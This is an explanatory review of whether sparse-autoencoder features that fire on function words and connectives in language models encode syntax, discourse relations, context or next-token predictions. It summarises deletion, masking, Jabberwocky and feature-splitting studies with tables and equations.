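# Function-Word and Transition Features in Language Models: Do They Carry Syntactic or Discourse Structure?

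## What are function words, and what is a feature that fires on them?

Function words are small grammatical words such as "of", "the", "and" and "but". A function-word feature is a pattern of activity inside a language model that appears, or fires, on these words. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Since 2023 researchers have had tools that split the network's activity into thousands of separate features, each active on only some words. A feature that fires whenever a text mentions Texas is easier to name than one that fires on "but", which occurs in writing on any subject. The "but" feature could correspond to the joining of two clauses, the contrast between them, or the network's prediction of what comes next.

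### Function words and content words

Function words (articles, prepositions, conjunctions, pronouns and auxiliaries) mainly mark how other words relate. Content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and most adverbs) have lexical meanings of their own. Function words belong to small classes that are called closed because speakers almost never add to them. English has not gained a new article in centuries, though it gains new nouns every year.

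Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, looked for three supposed properties of function words in parsed text from 186 languages. In each language, a small set of function words made up a disproportionate share of the text. Function words also attached to a narrower range of word classes than content words did; "the", for example, attaches to nouns. And they tended to sit at the edges of phrases, with a median ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.58 for content words. This last comparison is rougher than the other two because its function words are prepositions, determiners and conjunctions, while its content words are only adjectives and numerals.

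The line between function words and content words is blurred, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. For their English experiments they used 116 function words and left out pronouns, numerals and words of degree. Pronouns often serve as subjects or objects, so changing one can remove a participant from the sentence. Numerals and degree words behave partly like adjectives in many languages. Someone with a different purpose would draw the line elsewhere, and most textbook lists include pronouns. The same spelling can also belong to both classes, as "has" is a function word in "has written" and a content word in "has a car".

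Seven of the thirteen words in "The report that the committee wrote in March was late, but nobody complained" are function words.

| Word | Class | What it does in the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | article | opens the phrase "the report" and presents the report as one the reader can identify |
| that | relative pronoun | opens the clause about the report and stands for the thing the committee wrote |
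| the | article | opens "the committee", the subject of that clause |
| in | preposition | ties "March" to the writing, as its time |
| was | auxiliary | links "the report" to "late" and marks past tense and singular number |
| but | conjunction | joins the two main clauses and signals a contrast |
| nobody | pronoun | serves as subject of "complained" and makes the clause negative |

"Was" and "nobody" are the doubtful cases. "Was" doesn't help another verb here, so some grammars wouldn't call it an auxiliary, though it has very little meaning of its own. "Nobody" has more, since replacing it with "somebody" gives the clause the opposite meaning.

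Function words make up roughly half of English text, and a handful of them account for much of that. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English from the 1960s, "the", "of" and "and" make up about 13 of every hundred words.

Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, gives a reason for this. Sentences use the word classes at comparable rates, but the classes differ hugely in size. English has three articles, counting "a" and "an" separately, and probably more than 10,000 nouns, so an article comes up far more often than the average noun. Words within a class also differ in frequency because of their meaning. For example, "thing" is used more than "submarine" because it fits more objects. Lestrade's simulations approximate Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, only when they include both differences in class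 size and differences in meaning. *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* also traces the law to the mixing of word classes, and reports that nouns or conjunctions taken alone do not follow it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Most function words are single tokens. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), which compares model vocabularies, finds that a function word is more likely than a content word to have its own token. Some researchers instead study "function tokens", meaning the most frequent tokens of any kind. This wider set would include the comma and the full stop in the example sentence.

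Nearly all the models in this research are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as follows. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them, so a token's vector is always the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts each token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

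A layer usually has two parts. Attention heads read information from the vectors of some tokens and write it into the vectors of others. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately, so everything a token's vector holds about its neighbours arrived through attention. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack").

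At the bottom of the network, the vector at "but" in the example encodes little except the word itself. At the top, it has to yield a prediction of the next word. In between, attention can add information about the late report, the committee and March. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the residual stream's space is often reserved for information about tokens other than the current one. Features on function words are hard to name because the same vector can hold the word, its context and a prediction.

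### Sparse autoencoders

Reading these vectors directly rarely works, because a single neuron, which is one number in the network's activity, often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is that the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activity. This can work as long as only a few features are active at a time.

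A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that tries to undo this packing. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and rewrites it as

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of that feature on this token, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the error, meaning whatever the dictionary of directions fails to capture. Leaving the constant aside, activation equals the sum of strengths times directions, plus error. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, the strengths come from one linear step, after which the SAE sets every negative value to zero:

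$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

The SAE learns $W_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ along with the directions. Training penalises both the error and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any given token. With invented numbers, the vector at "that" in the example might come out as 6 times a direction for the word "that", plus 2 times a direction for "just after a noun", plus 1 times a direction for official documents, and 0 times every other direction.

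*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies SAEs to the residual stream after every layer of a GPT-2, a Gemma and a Llama model. For GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers, it uses about 32,000 directions. Each layer has its own SAE, so a feature that fires on "but" after layer 3 and one that does so after layer 10 belong to different dictionaries and may have little in common.

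The SAE supplies directions and strengths but no labels, so someone looks at the texts on which a feature fires and proposes a name. If a feature is seen to fire on the word "that", the label "start of a relative clause" is still a hypothesis about what it represents. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

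In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report that the error term accounts for 1 to 15 percent of the variance for their SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model. When they removed the residual-stream errors from the parts of the model they were studying, performance dropped severely. SAE features may therefore miss some of what a model encodes at a function word.

### What a decoder can know at "that"

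GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama are decoders: they read from left to right and predict the next token. Their attention is causal, which means that a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. An encoder, the other main kind of model, reads the text in both directions. (The two halves of an SAE also go by the names encoder and decoder, which is an unlucky coincidence.)

At "that" in the example, a decoder has read three words: "The report that". Two kinds of clause can follow. In "the report that the committee wrote", a relative clause identifies the report as the one the committee wrote. In "the report that the committee lied", the clause states what someone reported. *Fine-tuning a Subtle Parsing Distinction Using a Probabilistic Decision Tree* (2022) illustrates the same difference with "the man that I saw" and "the fact that I saw a man", which look alike but differ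 in structure. Grammatical annotation distinguishes the two. The *acl relcl* guideline page of Universal Dependencies, a widely used standard for parsed text, tags the relative "that" as a pronoun, whereas the "that" after "fact" is a conjunction. Annotators can see the whole sentence when they assign these tags.

After "The report that", the next few words may not show which kind of clause "that" introduces. "The committee" fits either a relative clause or a complement clause. "Wrote" makes a relative clause likely, since the verb does not yet have an object, but "The report that the committee wrote letters was false" is also grammatical, and its clause is a complement. "Lied" in place of "wrote" suggests a complement clause, but if "about" follows, a relative clause is possible again.

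At "that", the decoder's vector can hold only a prediction of what kind of clause will follow, and the preceding noun affects that prediction considerably. After "man", a clause stating content is close to impossible. After "fact", it is more likely than a relative clause, and "report" allows both. So a feature that fires on "that" after "fact" and never after "man" might seem to detect clause type, but the identity of the noun would explain the pattern just as well. If the model does settle on a structure, the result has to appear at later tokens, perhaps "March" or "was".

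Some evidence suggests that decoders keep track of such open choices. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examines how Pythia and Gemma-2-2B process sentence beginnings that allow two parses, and identifies features tied to the competing readings. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on those features pushed the predictions towards the opposite reading, while intervening on random features did not.

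### Five things such a feature might represent

The simplest possibility is that a feature represents the word itself, firing on every "that" whatever the sentence. We can expect many such features. *Tokenized SAEs* points out that training text contains common single tokens and pairs of tokens far more often than any particular wider context, so an SAE tends to use features to reproduce the current token. The paper proposes adding a lookup table with one entry per token to do this instead. In GPT-2 small, the table generally let the SAE reach the same quality about eight times faster, which suggests that a good share of its training had gone into reproducing tokens.

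A feature might instead represent a grammatical role. It would then fire on "that" in the example and on "which" in the same position, but not on "that" in "that committee", where the word specifies which committee is meant.

Connectives such as "but" also signal a discourse relation, which is how one stretch of text relates to another. In "the report was late, but there were no complaints", the relation is contrast. A feature for contrast should also fire on "however" and "although", but not on the "but" in "nothing but trouble", which means "except".

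Or the feature may have little to do with the word it fires on. By the time the model reaches "but", attention may have carried forward information that the text is about committees and late paperwork, and a feature active there could represent that topic. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) examines the related question of whether function tokens help keep earlier context available. It reports that extra commas at clause boundaries made predictions degrade less, but it does not identify a feature that stores a topic.

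The remaining possibility is that the feature represents the coming word. At the second "the" in the example, the model has to predict something like "committee", and a feature active there may be part of that prediction. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a separate class for features in the later half of the network that peak on words such as "is" and "the". Its procedure names each of these features after the nearest content word within seven tokens, searching forwards for articles. This rule largely assumes that the features predict coming words, so the labels are a good reason to look for predictive features but weak evidence that the labelled features are predictive.

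These five readings can combine. A feature might fire on "in" only before a date, which mixes the word, its role and an expectation about the next token. In ordinary text, "the" nearly always opens a noun phrase and is nearly always followed by a noun or an adjective, so a list of the places where a feature fires will often fit three readings equally well. Distinguishing them requires tests that change one factor while holding the others fixed. The right reading may also differ between features, layers and models.

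## Do language models rely on function words?

The evidence suggests that language models use function words, at least nearby ones, so features that fire on these words may matter. Small models learn grammar less well from text that lacks function words, and deleting these words from the input makes somewhat larger models answer fewer questions correctly. Function words far back in a text seem to help much less.

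### Learning from altered English

Yang and colleagues found that function words across languages are frequent, tied to particular structures and usually at the edges of phrases. To test whether these properties help a model learn grammar, they rewrote English Wikipedia in six ways, each disturbing at least one of the properties while keeping the content words the same. They then trained GPT-2 Small models from scratch on each version and on the unaltered text, which had about 76 million words.

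Yang and colleagues tested their models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For example, "Brian thought that Rebecca was criticizing him" is grammatical, but changing "him" to "himself" makes it ungrammatical. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. They altered the test sentences in the same way as the training text and left out categories where the function word itself decides the answer. For comparison, they also trained 5-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short word sequences.

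| Training text | Function words in it | GPT-2 accuracy (%) | 5-gram accuracy (%) | Spread of function-word heads (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | the usual 116 | 72.7 | 55.5 | 2.74 |
| None | none | 60.7 | 54.1 | – |
| Five | one word for all determiners, one for all prepositions, and so on | 70.9 | 55.4 | 2.87 |
| Many | ten invented words for each real one | 69.7 | 52.8 | 3.53 |
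| Next-word rule | the following word alone decides which one appears | 67.4 | 56.1 | 3.60 |
| Shuffled | usual positions, random identities | 67.0 | 53.4 | 3.64 |
| Moved | next to the word they depend on, often away from the phrase edge | 69.7 | 54.5 | 4.02 |

GPT-2 did best on natural English, although the difference from the five-word version was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). Breaking the link between function words and structure lowered scores by more than 5 points, while changing how often the words occur or where they appear lowered them by 3 or less. Yang and colleagues tentatively suggest that function words can mark both where a phrase begins and what kind of phrase it is, and that other cues may make up for a lost boundary more easily than for a lost label. The 5-gram models' scores barely changed across these conditions, and improved slightly under the next-word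 rule, so the GPT-2 results probably don't come from short word sequences alone.

The 12-point drop in accuracy without function words likely overstates the damage. Accuracy fell most, by 30.6 points, on irregular verb forms. Removing auxiliaries turns "has broken" into "broken", so using "broken" for "broke" may no longer be an error in the altered language. Accuracy on matching "himself" or "herself" to the right noun didn't fall.

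Two of the other versions also have a problem. Yang and colleagues had each model pick the sentence in its own version of English from seven options. Most models chose correctly more than 96 percent of the time, but the shuffled model scored 16 percent and the many-word model 6 percent, where chance is about 14 percent. They take this to mean that these two versions are much harder to learn as languages. If so, the two models' lower BLiMP scores don't reflect grammar alone.

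### Heads that attend to function words

Yang and colleagues also looked for attention heads that specialise in function words. For each head and each word in the test sentences, they found the other word with the strongest attention link, in either direction, and counted how often it was a function word. They then identified the top-scoring head in each BLiMP category. After training on natural English, a few heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4 of GPT-2's twelve, scored highest in most categories. Disturbing structure or position spread the top scores over many heads. The last column of the table gives this spread as entropy, with lower values meaning fewer heads.

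Yang and colleagues describe the concentration as stable across training runs, but their results make this doubtful. The three natural-English runs gave 2.05, 2.47 and 3.71 bits. With the random seed that gave 3.71 bits, three of the five altered versions with function words had more concentrated heads than natural English did.

Even a reliable attention pattern may have little influence on what a model predicts. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, examined four heads in GPT-2 Small that attend from verbs to their subjects. In a sentence such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to "bed", and checked whether the model then preferred "made" to "blooming" as the next word. On a scale from 0 (the model treats "bed" as the subject) to 1 (it treats "flower" as the subject), the average score fell from 0.94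 to 0.72, so the model still mostly favoured the right noun. On one of their two measures, the effect wasn't reliably larger than that of redirecting four random heads.

These are subject-verb heads. Yang and colleagues did not redirect their function-word heads in the same way, so we know where those heads direct the model's attention but not how much the model's grammar depends on them.

### Masking and deletion

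A more direct test of reliance is to take function words away from a model that has already learned to use them. Yang and colleagues did this by masking the words, which blocks all attention to and from them but leaves them in the sentence as empty placeholders, and by deleting them, which closes the gaps.

Deletion hurt more overall, which Yang and colleagues read as a sign that the positions of function words help even when their identities are unavailable. Every model did significantly worse after deletion. The model trained on natural English lost the most, and the shuffled and next-word models lost the least. None of these three had seen text without function words, so unfamiliar input can't easily explain why the natural model lost more. However, it also started with the highest score, so it had more room to drop.

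The evidence from masking is weaker. The many-word model had the largest average drop, but the drop wasn't statistically significant and results varied considerably between training runs. In these small models, there is good evidence that function words matter to grammatical judgments, but less evidence that blocking attention to them has a consistent effect.

### How much context a function word's vector holds

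Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, asked how much of the preceding text one can recover from a single token. They combine the token's vectors from all layers into one vector $e_i$ and feed it to a trainable copy of the model, which learns to reconstruct everything before that token. The score is the copy's loss on the true text:

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

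Razzhigaev and colleagues measured how much usable context a token's vectors hold, with a lower loss meaning more context. On Wikipedia passages, determiners and punctuation had the lowest average loss in every OPT, Phi and Llama model they examined. Prepositions also had low losses, while those of nouns and adjectives were among the highest. The researchers suggest that models use these seemingly unimportant tokens to gather context. This idea is close to the "function token hypothesis" that very frequent tokens bring together the features most useful for prediction.

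The score is a limited measure of memory. It pools all layers, so it can't show where in the network the context is stored. The copy is also a language model, so a low loss may come partly from good guesses about typical text.

Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted words from two tests. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions with four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. BABILong hides the facts needed for an answer among up to 4,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. "Stopwords" are very common words, mostly function words, that text-processing software has traditionally discarded. For the last column, GPT-4o removed only the stopwords and punctuation it classified as safe to delete.

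| Test and model | Original accuracy (%) | Points lost: articles | Points lost: punctuation | Points lost: stopwords | Points lost: stopwords and punctuation | Points lost: GPT-4o's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
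| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| BABILong, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| BABILong, Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| BABILong, Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 |

Deleting stopwords lowers Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by 6.5 points, a substantial loss given that the model starts 18 points above chance. But the memory explanation doesn't easily account for what happens with articles. Determiners, the class that includes articles, hold some of the most recoverable context, yet deleting articles lowers MMLU scores by at most 1.5 points and doesn't lower Llama-3-8B's BABILong score. Either the models don't rely much on that context, or other tokens carry it when the articles are gone.

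Removing other stopwords may do more harm simply because they change what a sentence means. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) gives the example of Cinderella looking *for* a slipper hidden *in* the castle, or *at* a slipper hidden *by* the castle. Without stopwords, both become "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle", so no model could recover the difference, however it stores context.

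But a word's meaning can't fully explain how much deleting it hurts a model. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting "the" has almost no effect on question answering but that deleting "a" does some harm, even though "a" seems to carry little information. The paper speculates that such words give the model somewhere to keep intermediate results. On BABILong, GPT-4o's careful deletions hurt Mistral and Qwen slightly more than deleting every stopword and punctuation mark did, which doesn't fit neatly with any account.

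### Distance, task and unfamiliar text

Two older studies found that distant function words add little to prediction. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) deleted words from the preceding 300 tokens and measured how much worse an LSTM, a type of recurrent network common before transformers, predicted the next word. Deleting content words more than five tokens back raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 65 percent. Deleting function words raised it by about 15 percent, not very different from deleting the same share of words at random. When the deletions began 20 tokens back, only deleting content words had a sizeable effect.

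O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, used the GPT-2 architecture and trained a new model for each kind of deletion, so that it could get used to the cut text. They cut words from a block of 512 tokens and left the text after it intact. Their measure of the loss is, in simplified notation,

$$A = \frac{L_{\text{cut}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

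where $L$ is the prediction loss with the cut block, the full block or no block at all. A value of 0 means that the deleted words added nothing, and 1 means that the cut block is useless. Keeping only nouns and verbs gave 0.13 on the first 256 tokens after the block. On the next 256, keeping only content words gave better predictions than keeping everything. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text made it harder for the model to overfit.

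Unfamiliar text explains part of the difference between these results and the losses that Razzhigaev and colleagues report. O'Connor and Andreas also ran their deletions on a model trained on ordinary text, cutting words only at test time. The same kinds of deletion then did considerable damage, although the task and the distances hadn't changed. Razzhigaev and colleagues also cut words only at test time, so some of their losses probably reflect unfamiliar input. Such input doesn't always do damage, though, because the LSTM received it too and was hardly affected by missing function words more than 20 tokens away.

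Distance explains much of the remaining difference between the results. Yang and colleagues removed function words from the sentence whose grammar the model had to judge, and even a model trained only on such text did worse. O'Connor and Andreas state that their experiments don't measure how models handle grammar within a sentence. A model may need "that" to parse the current clause but gain almost nothing from it 400 tokens later.

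But distance can't explain the results on BABILong, where the relevant fact may be thousands of tokens back and deleting stopwords still lowers scores by 4 to 9 points. The prompt-compression study also found that deleting a given word does more harm in long-context tasks. The task itself probably matters here, because answering a question can depend on exactly who did what several paragraphs ago, which seldom matters for predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article. O'Connor and Andreas warn that question answering might give very different results from theirs. Training a model on text without function words and then testing it on BABILong would help to separate the effect of the task from that of the unfamiliar input, but neither they nor Razzhigaev and colleagues did this.

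### Jabberwocky text

Researchers can also keep the function words and replace the other words with nonsense words. They call the result Jabberwocky text, after Lewis Carroll's poem. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (2020) gives the example "All Jabberwocks flug, but some Jabberwocks don't flug". English speakers can see the contradiction without knowing what "Jabberwock" or "flug" means.

Earlier claims that language models encode syntax rested on probes, small models that learn to predict a sentence's parse from a language model's vectors. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) checked these claims by training probes on ordinary sentences, then testing them on sentences where invented words with the right endings replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. With one of the two probes, the share of correct links between words fell by an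 average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, though BERT still beat a baseline without contextual information by 20.4 points. With the other, GPT-2 did slightly worse than linking each word to its neighbour.

So the probes had relied partly on the meanings of content words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, since the problem may be that the probes were never trained on nonsense sentences. Function words may have helped BERT keep its remaining lead, but so may word order and endings such as "-ed", which the nonsense sentences also preserved.

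Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a passage about federal and state law with nonsense in place of the content words. The model's translation recovered nearly the whole argument, though it turned medical-device labels into cigarette labels. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, tested GPT-5.1 on 150 such passages. Its translations had an average similarity of 0.59 to the originals, compared with 0.43 to random passages of the same genre. Only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did well, and base models couldn't do the task at all.

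Models recovered passages better when a higher share of the words were stopwords, which Lupyan and Yang take as support for the idea that these words narrow down the possible meanings. A simpler explanation is that more stopwords leave more of the original passage readable and less to guess. Lupyan and Yang's standard texts also kept punctuation, capitals, numbers and word endings, and used the same nonsense word each time a word recurred. In one example, they replaced every content word in a legal passage with "BLANK", so repetition gave no clue, and a model still recovered most of the passage.

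Nonsense words bring back the problem of unfamiliar input. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) partly avoids this by replacing content words with other real words of the same grammatical type, such as one singular noun with another, though the resulting sentences are still odd.

Familiar function words don't seem strictly necessary for handling structure. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces every word, including function words, with nonsense. Models still did better on grammars built from nested phrases than on grammars whose rules follow the linear order of words, though the gap was smaller than in English. Many of the neurons that mattered for English also mattered for the nonsense sentences. Models can apparently get some structure from the pattern of a sentence even when they have never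 seen the words that mark that structure.

### From behaviour to features

Deleting "that" from a sentence removes the word, any grammatical role its vector encodes, the context gathered at its position and the prediction made there. A drop in accuracy is therefore consistent with all five readings of a function-word feature. Masking is a little more specific because it keeps the position, but it still removes any information the token could pass on. Training on shuffled text comes closest to isolating structure. It shows that models learn grammar better when function words reliably indicate grammatical structure, but not whether the finished model has a feature for a relative clause or many features for particular words that together serve the same function.

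A model can also use a word as a cue without representing what the word means. In *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models*, Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2022) gave BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT sentences with a missing word, such as "A mother is not a ...", where "mom" would be a poor answer. They concluded that the models had not effectively learned what words such as "not", "or" and "all" do. These models are small and old by current standards, but a feature that fires on "not" in one of them would be weak evidence that the model understands negation.

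A model may also have features for function words even when deleting those words barely changes its behaviour. The "the" at the start of a long article may activate a feature that helps to predict the next noun and does nothing afterwards. Deleting that "the" would then have almost no effect on predictions much later in the article. To find out what such a feature does, an experimenter has to leave the word in place and change only the feature.

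## How do function-word features differ from content-word features?

Function-word features range from those for a single word to those active on more than a quarter of all tokens. Much of the difference between them and content-word features comes from word frequency. Training encourages an SAE to learn many versions of the same feature for a word as common as "the", but it may not learn even one for a rare noun. The evidence that models sharply separate the two kinds of word is weaker, because the features that come closest to marking function words as a group also fire on punctuation or names.

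### From one word to a quarter of all tokens

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports several clear cases from a small four-layer model. It divides the model's weights, the numbers learned during training, into thousands of components. Like an SAE feature, each component responds to only some tokens. One in the second layer responds to "it" or "It", whatever the text is about. Another responds to a whole word class, the coordinating conjunctions ("and", "or", "but"), and also to "&".

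A much broader component in the last layer matters on more than 25 percent of tokens. Most of these are delimiters, such as brackets and commas, or what Bushnaq and colleagues call "syntactic glue words", including "and", "the", "would" and "of". The component also responds, to a lesser extent, to the text right after them.

A feature can also respond to one word in one kind of text. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found many such features for "the", each tied to a different subject area. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites a similar observation, that a model may learn dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. The "the" features make more sense as a product of how SAEs learn than as grammatical distinctions, since "the" does the same grammatical job in a maths textbook as in a contract.

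### Feature splitting

SAEs with larger dictionaries tend to learn finer-grained versions of the features in smaller ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) explains the incentive with a toy model of two properties, A and B. Let A be "this token is *the*" and B be "this is legal text". An SAE with one feature for each property has both active on every "the" in a contract. With a third direction to spare, it can instead learn three features that never overlap: "the" outside legal text, legal text other than "the", and "the" in legal text. The average number of active features per token then changes as follows:

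$$p_A + p_B \;\longrightarrow\; p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of tokens with properties A and B, and $p_{AB}$ is the share with both. SAE training penalises active features, so the benefit of the split is proportional to $p_{AB}$.

That gain is much larger for frequent words. Suppose a million tokens of text include 60,000 occurrences of "the", 2 percent of them in legal text. Splitting off the legal "the" then saves 1,200 activations. If "submarine" occurs ten times in the same text, splitting its feature can save at most ten. Even a single feature for "submarine" would reduce the SAE's total error only slightly, so the SAE may lack one and approximate the word with broader features, perhaps for ships and for military text.

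By this reasoning, a very common content word such as "time" should also split. The difference comes from frequency, and most extremely common words are function words. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that feature firing rates move towards Zipf's law as an SAE trains, much like word frequencies, though we can't tell from this which words the most frequently firing features fire on.

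Splitting a feature can be useful. If a model treats "that" as a pronoun in some places and a conjunction in others, two features describe this better than one. *Interpretability as Compression* considers a split desirable when it introduces a new conceptual distinction. To limit splits that don't, the paper proposes choosing the SAE that gives the shortest overall description of the model's activity, because counting active features alone always favours splitting.

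It is unclear how many features a function word typically splits into. *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites measurements averaging about 1.5 to 3 features per concept, far below the dozens for "P". But these averages cover many concepts, and none of the measurements come from the exact SAEs used in the paper. The paper settles on 2.5 and concludes that a feature can be characteristic of certain tokens even if it fires in only 40 percent of the samples that contain them (1 divided by 2.5). This makes grammatical features harder to identify, because a feature that fires on 40 percent of the cases of "that" may represent a grammatical role the word has 40 percent of the time, or it may be one fragment of a feature for the word.

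Fragments also look less important than whole features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that when one feature is split into two, each has smaller weights, so a test that scores features individually gives each a lower score. It suggests this as one reason why a smaller share of features passed its tests in a Llama-3.1-8B SAE with 32,768 directions than in a Gemma-2-9B SAE with 16,384. The other suggested reason is that a larger dictionary lowers the percentage even if the number of specialised features stays the same.

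Frequency may not explain every difference between the two groups. Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, trained a two-layer LSTM and examined its gradients, which indicate how strongly each unit should change after the network tries to predict a word. They measured how concentrated a gradient $v$ is with

$$\chi(v) = \frac{\lVert v \rVert_2}{\lVert v \rVert_1}$$

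which equals 1 when a single unit takes all of the change and falls as more units share it. They report more concentrated gradients for function words than for content words, even after controlling for frequency. As part of that control, they compared 120 words of each kind with similar average frequencies. Frequent function words had concentrated gradients early in training and then levelled off, while frequent content words kept becoming more concentrated. Saphra and Lopez suggest that function words signal grammar reliably and so help to shape the network early on. But their result is about predicting a function word rather than reading one, and the network had only 200 units per layer, so it is weak evidence about SAE features in transformers.

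### Features that fire all the time

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, which they call dense. They removed the directions of these features from the activity of Gemma 2 2B at layer 25, its last layer, and trained a new SAE on the remainder. It learned very few dense features. An SAE trained after removing the directions of equally many ordinary features learned far more dense ones. Dense features at that layer therefore seem to reflect something in the model, rather than being just by-products of SAE training.

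They then sorted dense features into six classes, using a different test for each.

| Class | What the features track | Test for membership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4, positive or negative |
| Context-binding | the main idea at that point in a passage, which differs from text to text | steering: over 75 percent of the changes in the model's continuation go the expected way |
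| Nullspace | parts of the vector with little direct effect on which word comes next | share of the feature's input weights in that part of the space above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens the feature most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same letter |
| Meaningful-word | whether the token is a content word | score above 0.75 for predicting the feature's firing from word class |
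| PCA | the direction in which the model's activity varies most | similarity to that direction above 0.75 |

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features this way. They also found that removing the direction of some nullspace features from the model's activity changed the model's certainty about the next word much more than removing random features did.

The meaningful-word class of features is the most relevant to function words. Sun and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, which tags every word by word class, and checked how well the tags predicted when each feature fired. Their score averages the share of tokens where the feature fires that belong to a given word class and the share of tokens where it doesn't fire that fall outside that class. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect match is 1.

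No single word class predicted the dense features well. Grouping nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs together as "meaningful words" gave scores of about 0.8 for many features in the early layers. A feature would get that score if, for example, 80 percent of the tokens it fires on were content words and 80 percent of the tokens it doesn't fire on were not. A group of function words did worse, as did articles, prepositions and conjunctions individually. The group may have done worse because it left out pronouns, punctuation and numbers, which made it a poorer match for features that separate content words from everything else.

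One pair of features in layer 2 suggests how the two groups may be related. Feature strengths in an SAE can't be negative, so covering both ends of a single line takes two features, and dense features often come in such opposite pairs. In this pair, one feature fires on words heavy in meaning, and the other fires on names and on function words such as "the", "in" and "a". The second is better described as the low-content end of a scale than as a function-word feature, though names fit this description poorly because they count as content words under Sun and colleagues' definition.

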